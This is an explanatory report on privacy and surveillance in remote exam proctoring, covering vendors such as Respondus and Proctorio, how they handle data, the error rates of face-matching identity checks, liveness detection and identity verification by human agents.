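# Privacy and surveillance in online exam proctoring: identity checks, background services and device data

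## What a remotely proctored exam involves

Remote proctoring is the supervision of an exam over the internet while the test-taker uses their own computer, usually at home. Universities, licensing boards and the organisers of admission tests use it. The software checks who is taking the exam, restricts what their computer can do and records them while they work. This produces data about the test-taker, much of which ends up on computers the test-taker doesn't own.

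### Kinds of proctoring

The lightest kind uses only a lockdown browser, with no camera and nobody watching. The browser blocks other programs and functions during the exam. LockDown Browser, from the US company Respondus, fills the screen with the exam and stops the student from searching the web, opening files, copying and pasting, or sending messages. It does this by temporarily changing settings on the computer, according to *Privacy Complaint Report PI21-00001* (2024), the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's report on McMaster University's use of the software.

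Live proctoring adds a person who watches during the exam. That person usually works for the vendor, the company that supplies the software or service, but can also be the course's instructor. In the version Respondus recommends for small classes, the instructor watches students by video call, and the company records no video and produces no warnings.

In record-and-review proctoring, software records the session and a person may watch the recording later. In automated proctoring, software does part of the monitoring, such as checking identity or flagging suspicious moments for a person to review. The two are usually combined, since a flag is of little use without a recording to check. Respondus Monitor, an add-on to LockDown Browser, combines them, as does Proctorio, which Chico State's *Proctorio Faculty FAQ* describes as automated software with no live proctor.

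Students often can't tell from a product's name whether proctoring will be automated or involve a live person. The University of Illinois' *ProctorU* page lists one automated service and two that involve live proctors under that brand. UConn's *Proctoring Information for Students* lists LockDown Browser with either Monitor or a live instructor.

Proctoring software can be a browser extension, a complete browser or a desktop application. An extension is a small program that the student adds to an ordinary browser, and it can do whatever its permissions allow. Some of the complete browsers and desktop applications install background services, which run without a visible window. In *Re-Examining the Examiners*, Hutchinson, Ly and colleagues (2026) found that several vendors had moved from extensions to custom software, and they suspect the vendors wanted to avoid the limits that browsers place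 on extensions. A phone can also serve as a second camera.

### One exam from start to finish

When an instructor has turned on both LockDown Browser and Monitor for a final exam, the student installs the browser and opens the exam through the learning management system, the website where the university keeps its courses and tests. According to Respondus's (2026) privacy supplement for Monitor, the student needs no account with the vendor because the learning management system sends their name and an identifying code to Respondus's server, which stores them. UWinnipeg's *Respondus Privacy Notice* also lists "device identification including IP address", but the Monitor supplement mentions IP addresses only for students who use the help service.

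The student then goes through up to eight screens before the first question, according to DMU's *Student Perspective of Monitor Process*, a university help page. They accept the terms of use and record five seconds of video to test the camera and microphone. If something doesn't work, they can open a chat with support staff. The chat sends their name and IP address, and their email address if they want a transcript, to an outside customer-support company, and Respondus keeps this information for up to a year.

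The identity check comes next. The student takes a photo of their own face and then holds a photo ID up to the webcam. Respondus stores the picture of the ID on its server, where the instructor can see it. Depending on the card, the picture may show a home address, a passport or driver's licence number, sex and national origin. Respondus does no further processing of the ID, so nobody compares the card with the face unless the instructor does so later. The University of Missouri System's *Supported online proctoring options* lists "No" for ID verification for this pair of products and "Yes" for Honorlock, a competitor. Some products use software to match the face to the card.

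For the room scan, the student picks up the laptop and turns it around to show that no other devices, notes or books are nearby. This short video may well show a bedroom. The Ontario commissioner noted that recording at home can capture details of a student's living conditions unrelated to the exam. Queen's University warns students that a remote proctor may ask for another scan after a washroom break.

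The last screen confirms that the software can find the student's face. Monitor also computes a face template, a list of numbers derived from a face image and used to compare faces, to check that the person who started the exam is still the one in the frame. In the June 2026 supplement, Respondus says that the template exists only in the computer's temporary memory and disappears when the exam ends. But in its student terms of January 2026, Respondus (2026) says that the processing may happen on a server, which clears the template within two days. The product may have changed in between, or the terms may be out of date. If the template stays on the student's computer, the vendor never receives the measurements of the student's face. A university administrator can switch the feature off.

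During the exam, Monitor sends webcam video and sound from the student's computer, and may also send a screen recording. It may also log how long the student spends on each question. GVSU's *Student Privacy and Security* explains that the webcam video is encrypted in transit and stored on Amazon Web Services rather than Respondus's own site. The software looks for faces and handheld devices, and it can show the student a warning when it can't detect their face. Many flags record routine technical problems, such as a dropped internet connection or an unplugged webcam. A student who quits early has to type in a reason, which the instructor will read.

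A live-proctored exam differs most at the beginning. AAMC's *Remote Proctoring* page tells applicants to US medical schools to install a secure browser, share their screen, and show an ID, which the proctor checks with the help of facial-recognition software. The proctor may then ask to take control of the computer, change settings and close programs while the applicant watches. At Testgrid, which runs tests for recruiters, the proctor does this through LogMeIn Rescue, a remote-support tool, according to its *Starting your Online Proctored assessment*. So a stranger sees the test-taker's screen and room live, and the computer runs software from one more company.

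After a student finishes a Monitor exam, Respondus continues its analysis by comparing the session with a baseline drawn from all the videos Monitor has analysed, and with other students' sessions in the same exam. It then weighs the results to give the session a "review priority" for the instructor. According to VCCS's *Respondus Monitor* guide, the instructor sees a class list with each student's priority and, where available, grade. The instructor can also watch the start-up recordings and use thumbnails to open the video at a given moment. VCCS regards Monitor mainly as a deterrent, so it lets instructors decide how much to watch.

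McMaster is stricter about access to recordings. Its instructors receive a spreadsheet of flags but cannot open a recording without authorization from the university's Academic Integrity Office. Apparently nobody at McMaster watched the great majority of the recordings, since the university reviewed them in only two cases between 2020 and the commissioner's investigation. Both cases led to misconduct charges.

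The institution, meaning the university or other body that requires the exam, decides how long data is kept before deletion. Examity, another vendor, usually keeps data for 60 days, or for a year if the session raised a red flag, according to its *Privacy & Security* page. Instructors can also download Monitor videos, and deleting the vendor's copy does not delete theirs. The software also has to be removed from the computer. McMaster told students they could remove LockDown Browser after the exam, but later acknowledged to the commissioner that it had not looked into whether removal deleted everything.

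### Who decides about the data

Most of what these steps produce is personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. The Ontario commissioner counted names combined with course information, ID photos, and audio and video recordings as personal data. A recording is still personal data after the vendor removes the student's name, because it contains the student's face and voice.

Biometric data, a more sensitive kind of personal data, are measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as a face template. McMaster used the term more broadly to include facial expression, posture, direction of gaze and "verbal elements". Respondus says only that some laws may treat its temporary templates as biometric information. What counts as biometric data therefore varies, and this can affect legal duties.

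European law distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Usually the institution is the controller and the vendor is the processor, and Respondus' *EU, UK, Switzerland, and EEA Privacy Supplement* (2025) assigns the roles this way. The vendor's subcontractors, such as the company that hosts the video, process data for the vendor. Instructors act for the institution when they choose the settings for each exam, read the flags, and decide or recommend whether to treat something as a violation. A student who wants a recording deleted, or wants to avoid Monitor altogether, therefore has to ask the university. Respondus warns in its student terms that opting out may leave a student unable to complete the course.

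The division of roles between institution and vendor is less clear in practice. Examity becomes the controller of payment data when a test-taker pays for the session directly. Respondus reserves the right to use random samples of recordings for its own purpose of improving its product. An institution can also be formally in charge under terms it largely didn't write. McMaster produced no separate contract for Monitor, so the commissioner concluded that the vendor's standard terms applied. Under Ontario law, the university was still responsible for the data.

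### From the pandemic to 2026

Remote proctoring was in use before the pandemic. *Proctoring Software in Higher Ed* (2021), by Royce Kimmons and George Veletsianos in EDUCAUSE Review, notes that by April 2019 Examity was reporting more than 500 colleges and employers as customers. In November 2020, after lockdowns had closed exam halls, Kimmons and Veletsianos searched the websites of 2,155 US and Canadian colleges and universities for the names of five proctoring services. They found at least one on 62.9% of the sites, and Respondus alone on 52.4%. The overall share was 65.8% in the United States and 39.2% in Canada, where Quebec, at about 9%, was far below the other large provinces. A mention suggests that someone on campus used the software, but it doesn't show that every course did.

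Evidence on use in 2026 is patchier. Hutchinson and colleagues counted 1,172 reviews of proctoring extensions in Google's store up to the end of 2020 and 2,412 from the next four years, but reviews are a poor measure of use, particularly when they average 1.5 stars out of five. In their survey, test-takers were more comfortable with proctoring than students had been in 2020. The University of Florida added Proctorio as a second option in fall 2026. The University of Colorado Boulder had decided not to provide a campus-wide service, although its business school kept Proctorio. In the university's *Online Proctoring Needs Assessment*, the IT office gives low use, rising licence fees and harm to students' learning experience as reasons for the decision.

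Many UK universities give remote exams without proctoring. For *Widespread use of summative online unsupervised remote (SOUR) examinations*, Newton and Draper (2025) sent freedom-of-information requests to UK universities about the 2023/24 academic year. Of 119 universities, 93 used remote online exams. Of the 90 that answered the question about proctoring and lockdown browsers, 67 used neither for any of these exams.

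That looks much riskier now that chatbots have become able to pass exams. In scores collected by Newton and Draper, the first public versions of ChatGPT averaged 54% on multiple-choice exams, the GPT-4 version averaged 75%, and GPT-4o scored 94% on the UK's medical licensing assessment. All of these models are now old. Newton and Draper also describe an experiment in which researchers mixed ChatGPT's answers with those of real students. The markers, who didn't know, gave the AI's answers higher marks on average and almost never noticed anything wrong. Earlier kinds of cheating often left evidence because they involved another person or copied text. If markers can't spot cheating in the finished script, an institution has to prevent it while the student is writing, and this is now the main argument for controlling the student's device.

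It is also an argument for giving up on remote exams, and two large testing bodies have largely done so. ACCA, the global accountancy body, has held its session-based exams in centres since March 2026, except in countries where it has no centre. It cites concerns about security "as technology evolves", and its chief executive, Helen Brand, said safeguards could no longer keep pace with cheating methods, particularly those that use AI, as Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards* reports. ACCA has more than 500,000 students, though most already chose to sit their exams in a centre.

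The change was bigger for the LSAT, the US law school admission test. About 40% of its test-takers were testing remotely when its organiser, LSAC, announced a return to centres from August 2026. In *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*, Krinsky wrote that this group accounted for most score holds, the delays LSAC imposes to protect the integrity of results. LSAC had already suspended online testing in mainland China over organised cheating services. Krinsky did not mention AI, but gave another reason for the return: most of the few people who could not finish the test because of technical or other problems were taking it remotely.

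The best reason for remote exams seems to be that some people can't easily use a test centre, and even these bodies kept them for some test-takers. Under LSAC's *LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon* (2026), US test-takers can ask to test remotely if they are more than 180 miles or three hours' drive from an available centre, or if their disability accommodations, such as a human reader, would disturb others. LSAC found that 99.7% of domestic test-takers in November 2025 lived within three hours of a centre. A single university can't offer its online students a comparable network of centres.

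Universities have other reasons too. McMaster allows Respondus in accredited courses, in mandatory courses, and where class size or the type of assessment calls for it. It says that professional certification in fields such as nursing and engineering may require proctored exams, a condition the university doesn't control. Cost is another reason, and McMaster told the commissioner that it gave priority to "administrative efficiency and commercial viability". Sometimes students bear the cost instead, as at Missouri, where they pay the fee for Monitor. An institution that has never met a student in person also needs some way to confirm that the right person sat the exam, and Respondus's student terms list this first among the purposes of monitoring.

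## Automated identity checks by face matching

An institution that never meets its students can use software to compare a student's face on webcam with the photo on their ID card. Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues note in *Watching the watchers* (2022) that automation saves vendors staff costs and lets them check more candidates. But the software can reject an honest candidate just before an exam or admit an impostor. How often either error happens depends as much on the photos and on how similar the faces must be to count as a match as it does on the software.

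### From two photos to a decision

The check starts with a reference photo, usually from a student card or driver's licence, and a live picture from the webcam or phone. The software looks for a face in each picture and marks its position, a step called face detection. It then crops the face and usually rotates and resizes it so that the eyes are in a standard place.

A neural network turns each cropped face into a list of numbers called a face template, or embedding, which often has 128 or 512 entries. Developers train the network on photos of many people until it produces similar lists for photos of the same person and dissimilar lists for photos of different people. No single number corresponds to a simple feature such as the width of the nose.

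The software then calculates a distance between the two templates. For templates x and y with n numbers each, a common choice is the straight-line distance:

d(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²)

The software accepts the candidate if the distance is at most a threshold, t, and otherwise rejects them. Some software computes a similarity score instead and accepts the candidate if the score is at or above a threshold.

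Such a score should not be read as a percentage. Grother, Ngan and Watson warn in *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a tutorial from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that scores are not probabilities and have no standard scale. In their example, two algorithms compared photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One gave a score of 7438.78 and the other 0.38308, and both scores indicated a strong match.

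The system's owner chooses the match threshold, and the candidate probably never learns what it is. A threshold is also valid only for the setup in which it was measured. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026), a study of how researchers test face recognition, cautions that its thresholds do not carry over to a different face detector or crop size. A vendor that changes its face detector in an update therefore needs to test the threshold again.

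Face templates have no standard format, so one vendor's templates are generally useless in another vendor's matcher. This limits the harm if templates leak, but it offers less protection if the vendor also keeps the photos, because any matcher can turn those into new templates.

### Detecting a face without recognising it

Vendors often say that their software only detects faces. Honorlock's *Exam Taker Privacy Notice* (2022), for example, describes a feature that checks whether one or more faces are visible "without trying to identify any person". Such a feature needs no reference photo or template. It can detect an empty chair or a second person in the room, but not that one person has replaced another.

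Software has to compare faces to notice that someone else has taken the test-taker's place, and that is facial recognition even if no ID card is involved. Respondus Monitor makes this comparison with a temporary face template. Illinois students have sued proctoring vendors over biometric data, so a vendor that only detects faces has a legal reason to emphasize that it doesn't recognize them.

A detection-only product may still record the face. Honorlock's notice allows the company to keep photos, videos and each person's detection results for as long as the institution directs, up to three years after that person last used the service. Anyone who holds the video could run matching software on it later.

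### Two kinds of error

A matcher can fail to recognise the right person, which is a false non-match, or accept the wrong one, which is a false match. For a threshold t, the false non-match rate (FNMR) and false match rate (FMR) are:

FNMR(t) = genuine comparisons with a distance above t ÷ all genuine comparisons

FMR(t) = comparisons of different people with a distance of t or less ÷ all comparisons of different people

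Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. In an invented test with 1,000 comparisons of each kind, software with a threshold of 0.6 refuses 20 genuine pairs and accepts 30 false ones, so the FNMR is 2% and the FMR is 3%. A stricter threshold of 0.5 cuts the false matches to 4, but the software refuses 80 genuine pairs. At a looser 0.7, it refuses only 5 genuine pairs but accepts 150 false ones. Only better software or better photos can lower both rates at once.

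A false non-match harms an honest candidate, while a false match harms the institution and everyone who took the exam fairly.

A claim like "99% accurate" therefore means little by itself. Testers usually fix the FMR and report the resulting FNMR. *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation software, reports that NIST and FIDO, an industry alliance for login standards, require an FMR of at most 0.01% and recommend an FNMR below 5%. Neither body regulates exams, but the figures are useful for comparison.

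Testers need many comparisons to measure false matches that rare. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a well-known research collection, has 3,000 pairs of different people, so at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.01% a tester would expect 0.3 false matches in the whole collection. The trade news site Biometric Update reports in *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made over 500,000 comparisons of different people in an early test of matching selfies to ID documents.

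The FNMR can also leave out people for whom the software finds no usable face, because it makes no template and testers count this separately as a failure to capture. Grother and colleagues point out that a system which rejects poor photos at the start will have a lower FNMR afterwards. Either failure stops the candidate from passing the identity check. Rejecting photos by quality score may also turn away people whom the matcher would have recognised. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports tests in which poor scores did not always predict matching failures.

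### The 2022 tests of face-api.js

Burgess and colleagues examined four exam programs that US law schools and bar examiners used. The most common was Examplify, which 99 of the 180 law schools in their survey had chosen. They found that it contained face-api.js, a free face-recognition library, with ready-made models that anyone could download. Examplify compared the candidate with an existing photo before the exam, and a candidate who failed this check could not go straight on to the questions. Institutions could also set the program to repeat the check during the exam.

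Burgess and colleagues tested face-api.js and four other models on four collections of photos. MORPH-II contains police booking photos, and Multi-PIE contains posed pictures from a research study. LFWA+ and VGGFace2 contain everyday pictures with varied light and poses. To measure the FNMR, they used each person's earliest photo as the reference and compared it with later photos of the same person, up to 50 in most collections. To measure the FMR, they compared the reference with photos of 50 other people.

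Each cell gives the FNMR first and then the FMR.

| Collection | face-api.js | FaceNet | VGG-Face | OpenFace | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH-II | 0.66% / 21% | 7.5% / 14% | 4.1% / 78% | 5.7% / 72% | 12% / 2.2% |
| Multi-PIE | 9.2% / 19% | 9.2% / 50% | 1.9% / 83% | 8.6% / 77% | 11% / 48% |
| LFWA+ | 22% / 0.69% | 14% / 2.9% | 2.8% / 68% | 12% / 62% | 24% / 0.54% |
| VGGFace2 | 14% / 0.42% | 17% / 2.0% | 3.4% / 42% | 11% / 63% | 23% / 1.2% |

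VGG-Face rarely rejected the right person, but it accepted between 42% and 83% of the wrong people. Burgess and colleagues called models like this little more than "security theatre" and considered none of the five models suitable for automated checks. Even the lowest false match rate (FMR) for face-api.js, 0.42%, is 42 times the 0.01% cap.

The results for face-api.js on MORPH-II are nearly the reverse of those on LFWA+. Changing the type of photo can have the same effect as moving the threshold. Booking photos have similar framing and light, which probably makes the software score any two of them as more alike, whether or not they show the same person. A vendor that sets its threshold on one type of photo may therefore get quite different error rates on students' webcam photos.

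The set-up may also have made some models look less accurate than they were. Burgess and colleagues picked the four comparison models for their accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, and LFWA+ is drawn from the same collection. Yet on LFWA+, ArcFace failed to recognise the right person 24% of the time, at a false match rate of 0.54%. Its threshold or the way the researchers cropped the photos may have contributed.

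The researchers also broke down the FNMR by race for three of the collections. These are the figures for face-api.js:

| Collection | Black | White | Asian | Hispanic | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH-II | 0.57% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | – |
| LFWA+ | 23% | 22% | 18% | – | 21% |
| VGGFace2 | 20% | 13% | 14% | – | 11% |

On the VGGFace2 dataset, the software failed Black people about one and a half times as often as white people. On the MORPH-II dataset, it failed Black people about half as often as white people, though it rarely failed either group. Burgess and colleagues conclude that minority groups can do worse depending on how the photos were taken, and that this is hard for a vendor to correct. Their data had labels for race but not skin tone, so they couldn't separate the two.

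For face-api.js, the false non-match rate (FNMR) averages 11.47% over the four collections, and Burgess and colleagues use this figure to argue that Examplify would shut out many students. The average is a poor estimate of the error rate in a real exam, although the collections resemble exam photos in some ways. It gives equal weight to four very different kinds of picture, and leaving out MORPH-II would raise it to 15%. None of the collections consists of photos of students at their own webcams. Real candidates may also get instructions and a second try, which would lower the rate, or sit in a dark room, which would raise it. The false match rate (FMR) is also a poor guide to real exams, because the test paired strangers at random, while a real impostor may resemble the candidate.

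### Illustration: 10,000 candidates

In a hypothetical exam, 10,000 people sign in and 100 of them are impostors. The software has the average error rates of face-api.js, an FNMR of 11.47% and an FMR of 10.28%.

Of the 9,900 genuine candidates, the software refuses 9,900 × 0.1147, or about 1,136. Of the 100 impostors, it refuses 100 × (1 − 0.1028), or about 90, and lets in the other 10. The total is about 1,226 refusals, of which roughly 93% are mistakes.

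This is mostly because nearly everyone is honest. With only 10 impostors, the software would catch 9 but also refuse about 1,146 genuine candidates, so a refusal would be very weak evidence of cheating. Reviewers need to know this, or they may start by assuming that the candidate did something wrong.

### Illustration: 20 checks in one exam

Repeating the check gives the software more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the false non-match rate (FNMR) is 1%, the software checks a genuine candidate 20 times, and each check is independent of the others. The chance of passing all 20 is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so about 18% of genuine candidates would fail at least once.

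Real checks are not independent, because the face, camera and reference photo stay the same and the room barely changes. Someone with a poor reference photo or a lamp behind their head may fail repeatedly, while most people never fail. In the extreme case, 1% of candidates would fail every check and the other 99% would pass every one. If the average failure rate per check is 1%, the share of candidates who fail at least once therefore lies between 1% in this extreme case and 18% if checks were independent. Ten failures by one candidate may be the same problem recorded ten times rather than ten separate pieces of evidence.

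The average rate may also rise once the exam begins. In the first check the candidate looks at the camera on request, but Examplify took its later pictures silently at random moments. An advantage at this stage is that the software can compare these later pictures with the photo from the start of the exam rather than with an old ID card.

To imitate these conditions, Burgess and colleagues used Multi-PIE pictures with different head positions, expressions and lighting. All the models coped about equally well with heads turned up to 30 degrees. At 60 degrees, face-api.js had a relatively low FNMR, while the other models failed to recognise most people. Expressions made little difference, but accuracy fell sharply as the lighting became less like that in the reference photo. The lighting differences in the test were fairly extreme, but an exam can start in daylight and end after dark.

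### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Face recognition has improved greatly since those models came out. In NIST's continuing one-to-one evaluation, developers submit algorithms that compare two photos at a time. The test photos are secret, which matters because *Contamination at the Operating Point* found that accuracy at low false match rates can look about ten times better when the same people appear in the training and test data.

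At an FMR of one in a million, an algorithm from Rank One Computing, now called ROC, had an FNMR of 28% in 2017. Grother and colleagues show that the company had cut this to under 0.2% by 2023. Lower-ranked algorithms now perform well too. In a later update to the evaluation, which included more than 350 algorithms, one from Iris ID ranked 112th at comparing border photos but had an FNMR of just 1.08% at the same FMR, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

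Progress on easy photos has slowed. *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025), a talk from ROC at a NIST conference, showed that the best algorithms' accuracy on police photos had hardly changed in three years. Over the same period, errors on faces turned more than 45 degrees from the camera fell by more than two-thirds. The second result is more useful for checks during an exam, when people look down at their notes or away from the screen. *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reports that the leaders' results on the older tests were converging by August 2026.

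Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, found that error rates still differed between demographic groups in September 2026. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page attributes many false non-matches to poor photography, such as too little light on dark skin or a camera at the wrong angle for a very tall or short person. It also reports that false matches vary between groups even when the photos are excellent, perhaps because the training data contained too few people from some groups.

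For one competitive US algorithm, Grother and colleagues found that the false non-match rate (FNMR) ranged from 0.16% to 0.54% depending on country of birth. In an exam, groups with a higher FNMR are wrongly refused more often. The false match rate (FMR) can vary far more, by as much as a thousandfold between groups. It tends to be higher for women, older people, and people from Africa and much of Asia, although some Chinese algorithms have their lowest FMR on East Asian faces. Members of a group with a higher FMR are less well protected against impersonation.

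It's hard to say how much of this progress has reached exams. Proctoring vendors seldom seem to publish which matcher they use, and Burgess and colleagues identified face-api.js only by reverse-engineering Examplify. That finding is more than four years old, and the vendor may have replaced the library since. Education companies sometimes name their suppliers for other services. Instructure, which makes the Canvas learning management system, uses the identity-check company Veriff for transcript requests (Jadhav, 2026, *Instructure adds Veriff biometric ID checks to Parchment transcript requests*).

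A vendor that buys a well-known commercial matcher may not get one of the best. The algorithm from Onfido, an identity-check company that Entrust bought for more than $400 million, ranked 178th at comparing visa and border photos in January 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* (2026). The previous version ranked more than 100 places lower.

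### From the matcher to the whole check

Matching border photos also differs from matching a selfie to a driver's licence. Klare asked which vendor matched selfies to ID documents most accurately and answered, "No one knows!", because no ongoing benchmark covered the task.

DHS has since filled part of the gap with a one-off test, the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. It used consumer smartphones and 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 10 of 16 systems met all the minimum standards and 5 met the stricter goals. Paravision's system, one of the five, had an FNMR below 0.08%. Three other systems had FNMRs above 50%, and some made errors as early as cropping the portrait from the card.

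In the same test, the FMR depended heavily on the choice of impostor. When DHS compared people with similar demographic characteristics, the median system's FMR was 11 times higher, and only seven systems had acceptable rates.

Suppose a good matcher, with an FNMR of 1% and an FMR of 0.01%, checked the 10,000 candidates in the first illustration. It would wrongly refuse 99 genuine candidates, far fewer than the earlier 1,136, and would refuse practically all 100 impostors if they were random strangers. About half of its refusals would still be mistakes.

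Results get much worse when people use a complete product at home. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024), conducted with the US General Services Administration, tested five products on 3,991 people across the United States. Participants photographed their ID and their own face with their phones. The best product rejected 10.5% of them, three others rejected between 14.3% and 15.8%, and the fifth rejected 53.1%. At 10.5%, about 1,040 of the 9,900 genuine candidates in the illustration would fail, nearly as many as at the average rate for face-api.js.

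These refusals could come from any part of the process, including the photo quality, the document check and the liveness check. Three of the five products used matching algorithms that NIST had tested, so a NIST ranking evidently isn't enough to judge how well a whole product works. Participants never learned whether they had passed, so they couldn't correct a bad photo and try again. An exam that allows several attempts at the check should refuse fewer people.

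The study also tested whether refusal rates differed between groups by more than chance would explain. One product, with an overall refusal rate of 15.8%, refused Black participants and people with the darkest skin tones more often than expected. Another refused Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often than expected. The product with the lowest refusal rate treated all groups about equally, so an institution doesn't have to choose between accuracy and fairness here. It does need to ask for results from the complete product, broken down by group.

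Matching a face to an ID card confirms identity only if the card is genuine. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that DHS tested seven systems for telling genuine IDs from fakes, and none was robust. One system met the target for rejecting fakes, and another met the target for accepting genuine cards. A university can avoid this problem, and the need to collect a picture of a driver's licence, by comparing the candidate with a photo already in its records.

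### Liveness checks

A match shows that two faces are similar, not that a live person is at the camera, so some identity-check products add a liveness check. In an active check, the candidate follows random instructions, or the device does something unpredictable such as flashing coloured lights. In a passive check, the software analyses a photo or short video without asking the candidate to do anything.

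Liveness software can also refuse a real person or pass an imitation. DHS tested 6 active and 12 passive systems, and Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* calls the results "far worse than matching". Eight of the passive systems met the minimum standard for accepting real people, but only one met the minimum for stopping imitations. That system, again from Paravision, refused fewer than 0.5% of real people, passed 1.7% of imitations and took 2.3 seconds.

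An active system from Idemia refused 4.8% of real people, passed 3.3% of imitations and took 23 seconds. At that refusal rate, about 475 of the 9,900 genuine candidates in the illustration would fail before the software compared their faces. Active checks may be especially awkward for candidates who can't easily move their head or who are sensitive to flashing lights, so an institution that uses these checks needs to offer them an alternative.

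Forged and substituted images put pressure on vendors to collect more data. Klare considers the biggest threat to identity checks by phone to be input that doesn't come from the real camera, whether the images are forged or genuine, rather than deepfakes themselves. A still photo gives software little information to check. Grother and colleagues report that in a NIST test of 82 passive algorithms, accuracy was higher on video than on single images, and combining several algorithms also improved it. No algorithm worked well against every kind of imitation.

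A vendor that wants a more reliable check therefore has a reason to ask for a video instead of a photo, for particular movements, or for information from the device. The video may also show more of the room. But the liveness check takes seconds and nothing later in the exam depends on it, so the vendor could delete the footage immediately unless someone needs to review a rejection.

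## Identity checks with a human in the loop

When software refuses a candidate, a person can look at the pictures and overrule it, or an institution can have a person compare the face and ID from the start. A human in the loop is an imperfect safeguard because people are bad at comparing strangers' faces, and someone who checks a face by webcam may also see the candidate's home.

### Three ways to involve a person

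In a live comparison, the candidate connects by webcam and holds up an ID, and a person compares the photo with the candidate's face. ILG Exam360, one of the law-exam programs that Burgess and colleagues examined in 2022, worked this way. It also offered facial recognition, but a remote proctor made the final decision before the exam. Only one law school in their survey used ILG Exam360. Examplify used automated face matching to control entry to the exam, and a person reviewed a check only if it failed during the exam and the software flagged it.

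Proctorio now sells both kinds of check, and a third in which no one makes a decision until after the exam. Its *Privacy Notice*, last changed in October 2026, covers all three.

In Proctorio's Standard ID check, a trained agent compares the student with their ID in real time, without using a face template. Proctorio encrypts the picture of the ID and stores it with the exam recording, and only people approved by the institution can open it. If the institution turns on automatic re-verification, the browser extension also keeps an encrypted copy of the ID and webcam pictures on the student's computer, and software compares the faces at the next check.

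With Instant ID, the candidate sends a picture of the ID to an outside identity-check company, usually with a selfie if the institution wants a face comparison. The company's software tests whether the card is genuine, makes a face template and compares the selfie with the card. If the software refuses the candidate, a trained agent makes the final decision, so the refusal doesn't block the exam by itself. Proctorio doesn't say whether the exam can start before the agent decides. The agent uses the pictures the candidate has already sent, which saves the candidate a step but doesn't help much if a dark or blurred selfie caused the refusal.

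With Capture ID, the software checks only that something card-shaped is in the frame, and the institution can compare the card and face later. A variant called Match ID reads the card on the student's computer and can compare the faces there, but it only leaves a flag for the reviewer. Nobody has to wait for a decision, but a student whom the reviewer wrongly suspects finds out after the exam, when it's too late to improve the lighting and try again.

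| | Live comparison (Standard ID) | Software first (Instant ID) | Later check (Capture ID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the ID | Live agent, institution | Outside company, institution, and an agent after a refusal | Institution |
| Who sees the room | Agent, as far as the webcam shows it | Nobody live, but the selfie has a background | Institution, if it records video |
| Face template | No | Yes, if there is a selfie | No |
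| Wait before the exam | Until an agent is free | Short, unless the software refuses | None |
| After a wrong refusal | Candidate can respond at once | Agent reviews the same pictures | Candidate has to respond after the exam |

Other vendors combine these steps differently. Honorlock checks the name on the ID, keeps a photo of the card, and takes a photo of the candidate if a proctor will verify identity manually. According to its *ID verification and authentication* page, Honorlock uses no face recognition, so software doesn't match the candidate's face to the card. YouTestMe lets administrators request an ID by email and reject the exam attempt if the candidate doesn't upload one in time.

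### Attended and unattended checks

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) similarly divide remote identity proofing, the process of establishing that people are who they claim to be, into two types. In attended proofing, the applicant completes the steps in a secure video session with a trained agent. In unattended proofing, the process is automatic and the applicant doesn't have to interact with anyone. ILG Exam360's check resembles the attended type, and Examplify's resembles the unattended type.

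NIST wrote the guidelines for people who use government information systems, so they do not automatically bind universities. They are still a useful list of what a careful identity check involves.

In attended identity proofing, the applicant must stay in the agent's view during every step, and the video must be good enough for the agent to inspect the identity card. The agent needs training to notice signs of manipulation or coercion. The organisation may record the session only if it tells the applicant beforehand, obtains consent and publishes how long it keeps the video.

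NIST requires a liveness check and independent testing where software compares the faces, as it normally does in unattended proofing. Besides the 0.01% limit on false matches, the guidelines set a 1% limit on false non-matches, stricter than the 5% that *Position* reports as a recommendation. The error rate for any demographic group may be no more than 25% worse than the overall rate. The organisation must publish the test results and obtain explicit consent to use biometric data.

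NIST's rules for people who compare faces are much looser than its rules for software. These people, and anyone who reviews the software's refusals, must take a test every year and complete training that covers relatives, twins and lookalikes. But NIST sets no maximum error rate for either group.

Later checks don't clearly belong to either type. NIST defines unattended proofing as completely automated, yet it also lets an agent compare the pictures afterwards. In that case, the organisation must use technical checks to confirm that a live person and a real card were in front of the camera. A check like Capture ID, which only looks for a card-shaped object, would probably not meet this requirement.

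NIST allows both automated checks and checks by a live agent at its two lower levels of assurance, so it does not treat a live agent as inherently safer. The highest level requires an in-person visit. NIST does recommend that people who fail an automated comparison have access to a "trusted referee", an agent with extra training who can consider circumstances such as a recent change of name.

### How well people match unfamiliar faces

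Recognising someone you know is easy, even in a bad photo, but comparing two pictures of a stranger is harder than most people assume. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (2026) reports average accuracy of between 60% and 90% in laboratory tests, where guessing would give 50%. These tests use good pictures and often have no time limit.

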